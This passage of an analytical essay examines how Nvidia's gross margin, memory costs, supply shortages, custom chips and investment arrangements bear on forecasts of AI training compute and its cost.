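While spending is rising quickly, a company that pays the full markup is only a few months behind where it would be without the markup. After spending stalls, making up the same difference takes one to two years. If compute grows by 1.55x a year, a rate Nesov and romeo both considered plausible for 2028 to 2045, a gain of 1.5x to 2x is worth 0.9 to 1.6 years.

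A lower price would also postpone the stall, but only briefly. The cost of the largest training systems was growing 2.35x a year, so if data centres became 1.5 to 2 times cheaper, a company with a capped budget could stay on the old growth path for another 6 to 10 months. Nesov's $770bn system of 2030 would still cost $385bn to $513bn, far more than the $140bn that seemed borderline for 2028.

Spending hasn't stalled yet. In August 2026 Nvidia expected capital spending by the five largest cloud and internet companies to reach nearly $800bn in 2026 and $1.3tn in 2027. At $60bn per gigawatt, the first 4.25 gigawatts at the SoftBank Energy site would cost $255bn, although Nvidia gave no completion date and OpenAI may use much of the site to serve customers. Nesov's $140bn for 2028 now seems less likely to be an upper limit than it did in 2025. But Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending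 of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors. As long as they keep supplying money, removing the markup would bring growth in compute forward by months.

### What published forecasts assume about margins

The compute forecast for AI 2027 has no variable for Nvidia's margin. Dean calculated how much compute the world would have from the supply of chips, then worked out the cost. The cost of owning one H100's worth of compute falls from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027, or by a factor of 1.39 a year. That is the historical trend in price-performance, so Dean in effect held margins constant. He departs from this only in remarking that growth in the leading AI company's spending should slow as companies' own chips become more competitive.

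A lower margin would therefore change the costs in AI 2027 much more than the dates. Dean expected the leading company to spend $100bn on compute in 2027. If data centres cost half to two-thirds as much and sellers passed on the whole saving, the same compute would cost $50bn to $67bn. These are low estimates, because the company would already have some chips of its own and would also pay for electricity and staff. But chip factories would not produce any more chips, so the company could train larger models only by taking a bigger share of the supply, and its rivals would get the same discount.

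Epoch AI similarly projects that a single data centre could cost as much as $200bn within a few years, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Epoch AI found that the performance of the largest systems was doubling every nine months, because each year companies used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip became 1.6 times faster. Neither rate includes a change in margins. If the chips came from Nvidia, a lower markup would reduce the $200bn to between $100bn and $133bn without changing the projected performance.

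Nesov's forecast is affected differently by falling margins because it starts from a budget. When spending is fixed, a lower price buys more compute, so the second 2,000-fold increase arrives one to two years sooner. To include falling margins, a forecaster first has to decide whether money or chip supply will limit compute. If chips are scarce, the margin mostly determines who receives the money.

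### Whether the trend already includes gains like this

Nesov also questioned treating a fall in Nvidia's margin as a separate, one-time gain, because much of the past improvement in price-performance probably came from one-time gains too, and forecasters single out only the ones they know about. Packaging, for example, now puts more silicon into each unit, so the same compute needs fewer units to connect and house, but engineers can't keep doing this forever. If the 1.4x trend has always depended on somebody finding another such gain, a fall in the margin may be the next one, in which case adding it to the trend would count it twice.

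Nvidia's company-wide margin rose between 2016 and 2026, which partly answers this objection, since there is no sign that falling markups contributed to the trend over that decade. But a forecaster who adds a margin cut to 1.4x a year still assumes that the other sources of improvement can sustain 1.4x on their own, and romeo's separate estimate of those sources came to only 1.31x.

The mistake would matter most in short forecasts. A doubling spread over 22 years adds about 3% a year and raises annual growth from 1.4x to 1.44x. Over five years it adds 15% a year and raises annual growth to 1.61x.

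Another commenter on Nesov's post argued that chip research depends on chip revenue, so hardware improvements could almost stop if spending levelled off. A lower margin could have a similar effect by leaving chip designers with less money. If annual improvement slowed from 1.4x to 1.31x, ten years at the slower rate would cancel a doubling in compute per dollar. Nesov replied that advances in chipmaking take many years, so the investment of the 2020s may still be producing results in the 2030s. Nvidia could also afford to continue its research at lower prices. If it had sold the same products at half the price in fiscal 2026, research would have taken about 17% of revenue.

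## Whether the margin will fall, and who would get the saving

Nvidia's margin can shrink because its costs rise faster than its prices, and then the buyer saves nothing. Nvidia expects its margin to fall in early 2027 for this reason. Forecasters who expect a lower margin to make compute cheaper usually assume instead that Nvidia's price falls while its production cost stays the same.

### A lower margin without a lower price

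Take a product that costs $25 to make and sells for $100.

| Case | Production cost | Price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $25.00 | $100.00 | 75% |
| Competition lowers the price | $25.00 | $87.70 | 71.5% |
| Costs rise and the price stays the same | $28.50 | $100.00 | 71.5% |
| Costs rise and the seller adds the increase to the price | $28.50 | $103.50 | 72.5% |

The same fall in Nvidia's margin saves the buyer 12% if it comes from competition, but nothing if it comes from a 14% rise in costs while the price stays the same. If Nvidia adds the cost increase to its price, the buyer pays 3.5% more, even though the margin is still below 75%.

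Nvidia's forecast resembles the last two rows. In an August 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Colette Kress said she expected the gross margin to drop from 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027 (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). She expected it then to settle at 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, as price increases took effect. Kress blamed the drop on memory prices, which had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year". Nvidia had been absorbing the higher costs until then, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026).

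At a margin of 72.5%, the gross profit on the product in the table is still about $75. So the forecast for fiscal 2028 is roughly what would happen if Nvidia passed on this winter's cost increase dollar for dollar. If memory keeps getting more expensive, Nvidia will have to raise prices by more to hold that margin. If the production cost rose to $32, for example, the price would have to be $116, and the gross profit would be $84. Nvidia didn't tell investors how large its price increases were. When the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon brought up pricing on the call, Huang answered by describing demand. The example also ignores the move from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, which could affect the margin, as the arrival of Blackwell did.

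Nvidia changed its sales forecast with its November results but kept its margin forecast. The October quarter's margin was 74.8%, slightly above the 74% that Kress had predicted, a difference attributed to the mix of products. The company still expects 71% to 72% for the January quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), and 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also reports that Nvidia revised its pricing for that year because of rising costs.

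A 3.5% price increase would cancel about five weeks of progress at 1.4x a year, and a 16% increase would cancel more than five months. Buyers who move to a newer chip may still get more compute per dollar than before, but less than they would have without the price increase.

### Why a lower list price wouldn't produce more chips

Nvidia can't make as many chips as its customers want. In August, customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia had secured only enough supply for growth of about 70%, which would leave about 15% of the demand unmet. In November it raised its growth forecast for that year to 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). On 1 December its CFO, Kress, repeated the forecast and said that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth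 Outlook After Huang's Return*). Kress had previously expected supply to limit sales at least until the end of fiscal 2028.

If Nvidia cut its prices in these conditions, customers would order more chips, but Nvidia would have no more to send and would have to ration them more strictly. It already rations them to some extent. 卜 reports that Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and gives priority to those with data centres and funding ready. Excess demand at the current price also suggests that Nvidia could charge more than it does, at least for a while.

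Rental prices support the same conclusion. According to 卜's account of the November call, customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, and the rental price of the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60% since its launch. These are Nvidia's own figures, and Nvidia wants lenders to believe that its chips hold their value. "Up to twice" is a maximum, so the typical Hopper renewal price must have risen by less. Still, computing hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, so an increase of any size is unusual.

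Higher rents go to whoever owns the chips. Suppose a cloud company spends $2.00 an hour to own and run a GPU and rents it out for $2.50. If the rent rises 60%, to $4.00, the company's profit rises from $0.50 an hour to $2.00. These hourly figures are invented, but they show why a price cut by Nvidia might never reach an AI developer that rents. The cloud company would pay less for its next GPU, but the rent depends on how many customers are competing for the available GPUs, which the price cut wouldn't change. Developers that buy their own chips would keep the saving. So would those with long contracts at the old rates, until the contracts ran out.

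People who use AI models may not notice any of this. Nvidia also said in November that the price of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, had fallen almost 60% since May. Better software and newer chips can make tokens cheaper to produce even while the rent on each chip goes up. Nvidia says cheap tokens led people to use more of them, which increased demand for GPUs and pushed up rents.

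### What suppliers could take

Memory makers have so far gained the most from the shortage at Nvidia's expense. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% to 63%. If spending on the other components of each chip stayed the same, chip designers spent 57% more on memory. Part of that increase paid for more memory per chip, which made the chips better. In the increase that Kress described in August, however, Nvidia was paying more for the same memory.

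If memory is 50% to 63% of production cost, its price has to rise by 22% to 28% to raise the total cost by 14%. Nvidia buys memory from three large suppliers, and such an increase is almost all profit for them, since a shortage doesn't make memory much more expensive to manufacture.

A larger increase in memory prices could reduce Nvidia's margin much more. If memory were half of production cost and its price doubled, the cost of the product in the table would rise from $25.00 to $37.50. At an unchanged price of $100, the margin would fall to 62.5%. A forecaster who saw only the margin and assumed constant production costs would wrongly conclude that buyers were getting 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, when the amount had not changed.

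TSMC could also charge more. Epoch AI estimates that the dies and packaging in a B200 cost about $2,000, or 5% to 7% of the chip's price, so TSMC could double its charges and Nvidia would still have a high margin. Nvidia has some protection because no supplier wants to lose its largest customer, but that protection is weaker when the supplier has more orders than it can fill.

Competition among chip designers doesn't remove this problem. AMD, Google and Amazon also need high-bandwidth memory and rely on TSMC. If their chips improved enough to take orders from Nvidia while memory was scarce, the designers would bid against each other for memory. Nvidia's margin would fall, but much of the money would go to the memory makers.

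Memory makers' profits may do more than Nvidia's to end the shortage, because they give the companies that own the factories a reason to build more. Nvidia helps by ordering in advance. Its purchase commitments are put at $390bn, more than 13 times the cost of the goods it sold in the October quarter.

### Whether rivals can force Nvidia's price down

Nvidia's largest customers are also the companies best able to replace its chips with their own. The biggest cloud companies bought about $60bn of its data-centre products in the October quarter, more than half the total. Google, Amazon and OpenAI have designed their own accelerators. On the August call, Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, said that Anthropic was designing one too, and asked why Nvidia was investing in companies that wanted to compete with it. Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models, for one cloud or one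 service, whereas Nvidia's can be used for every stage of AI development in any cloud.

Customers can save money by buying custom chips even if Nvidia never lowers its prices. Suppose an AI company moves 30% of its chip budget to a custom accelerator that delivers twice as much compute per dollar. The same budget now buys 0.7 + (0.3 × 2) = 1.3 times as much compute, and Nvidia's margin on its remaining sales is unchanged. The gain would be smaller if the calculation included the cost of the rest of the data centre. Custom chips could therefore make compute cheaper for some companies without any sign of it in Nvidia's accounts, so forecasters have good reason to track the average price AI companies pay for compute as well as Nvidia's margin.

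Outside buyers of TPUs may save much less than Google does, because both Broadcom and Google take a margin. If Google paid Broadcom $2,500 for a chip that cost $1,000 to make, then resold it at a gross margin of 37.5%, the customer would pay $4,000. That is four times the manufacturing cost, the same multiple that Nvidia charges. Google could accept a lower margin to win customers, but while chips are scarce, it only has to offer slightly better value than Nvidia.

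Purchases by customers with alternatives are mixed evidence for the competitive threat. Amazon has its own Trainium chips, yet it agreed in August to deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Custom chips haven't replaced Nvidia's, but Amazon and OpenAI may still be unhappy with the price, since in a shortage a company may buy every accelerator it can get.

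Nvidia also has many customers that can't design their own chips. Smaller cloud companies, governments and other businesses make up most of the non-hyperscale part of its data-centre business, which took in $47bn in the October quarter. They want complete systems with software that already works. Kerravala argues that these systems, the software and the supply chain protect Nvidia more than the chips do. If so, a rival with an equally good chip would still have to discount it heavily.

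I expect real price competition to begin when supply catches up with demand, which Nvidia forecasts won't happen before early 2028. Nvidia's managers seem to allow for such competition. According to 卜, they were confident about pricing in November but didn't rule out adjusting it in response to competitors.

Nvidia's purchase commitments make a price war more likely if demand falls suddenly. Nvidia could have responded to a stall in spending by ordering less, which was one weakness in romeo's argument that margins would then collapse. That would be harder with $390bn already committed, most of it over the first three years. Unless its contracts allow it to delay or cancel, Nvidia would have to take delivery of parts for chips that customers no longer wanted at the old price, and selling the chips at a lower price would be better than writing off the parts.

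### Whether Nvidia's investments are hidden discounts

By August 2026 Nvidia had invested nearly $50bn in leading AI labs, some of which use the money to buy or rent its chips. If these investments are in effect discounts, the labs already pay less for the chips than Nvidia's gross margin suggests, because money spent on shares doesn't reduce that margin.

The $50bn is large compared with what the labs buy from Nvidia. Nvidia expected them to contribute about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year, which would be roughly $60bn if sales in the January quarter match its forecast. But Nvidia receives shares in return, so the labs get a discount only to the extent that it overpays for them. If a fifth of the $50bn were overpayment, the discount would be $10bn, or about a sixth of a year's purchases. Huang thinks Nvidia got a bargain and regrets not investing more. Outsiders will be able to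 judge the price better once the labs' shares trade publicly.

Nvidia's guarantees are easier to see as discounts, because a lab with Nvidia behind it can borrow more cheaply. 卜 puts the total at $118bn. If the guarantees lowered interest rates by two percentage points, borrowers would save about $2.4bn a year. Nvidia expects labs that rely on its balance sheet to account for about a quarter of its business next year. At the October quarter's sales rate, that would be around $108bn of data-centre products, so the saving would equal a discount of about 2%. This is a rough figure, partly because some guarantees cover smaller cloud companies. It also understates the value to a lab that couldn't have borrowed at all without a guarantee.

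Nvidia also gives some financially strong customers more time to pay. An extra 30 days is worth only about 0.4% of the price at an interest rate of 5%.

One arrangement with smaller cloud companies works more like insurance. Nvidia reassures lenders by promising to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else does. In return, it gets a share of the rental revenue above a set minimum. The cloud company therefore pays Nvidia more than the list price when rents are high, and Nvidia bears part of the loss if they collapse.

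Nvidia's support for AI labs doesn't create more chips while supply is short. Since Nvidia favours customers with funding, its support probably helps the labs it backs get chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. That could speed up their training, but it isn't evidence that compute is getting cheaper overall.

### Whether the margin pays for future progress

At present sales, a lower margin is unlikely to slow hardware progress by shrinking research budgets. In the October quarter NVIDIA returned $28.1bn to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, three times its operating expenses.

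The argument is stronger if prices fall because customers have stopped spending. Using the October quarter's figures, suppose Nvidia's prices halve and operating expenses stay at $9.2bn.

| Units sold | Revenue | Cost of goods sold | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as October quarter | $57.9bn | $29.2bn | $19.5bn |
| Half as many | $29.0bn | $14.6bn | $5.2bn |
| A third as many | $19.3bn | $9.7bn | $0.4bn |

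Nvidia could still pay for its research after losing half its unit sales as well as half its price. If it lost two thirds of its unit sales at that price, it would barely break even. It would make a loss if its operating expenses were the $11.0bn it expects for the January quarter, which is a week longer than usual. The table also leaves out the cost of surplus parts and any payments on the guarantees, which Nvidia would have to cover in the same slump. Nvidia has cash and could borrow, so it wouldn't have to cut research immediately. A lower markup and slower hardware progress would be most likely to occur together in a long slump.
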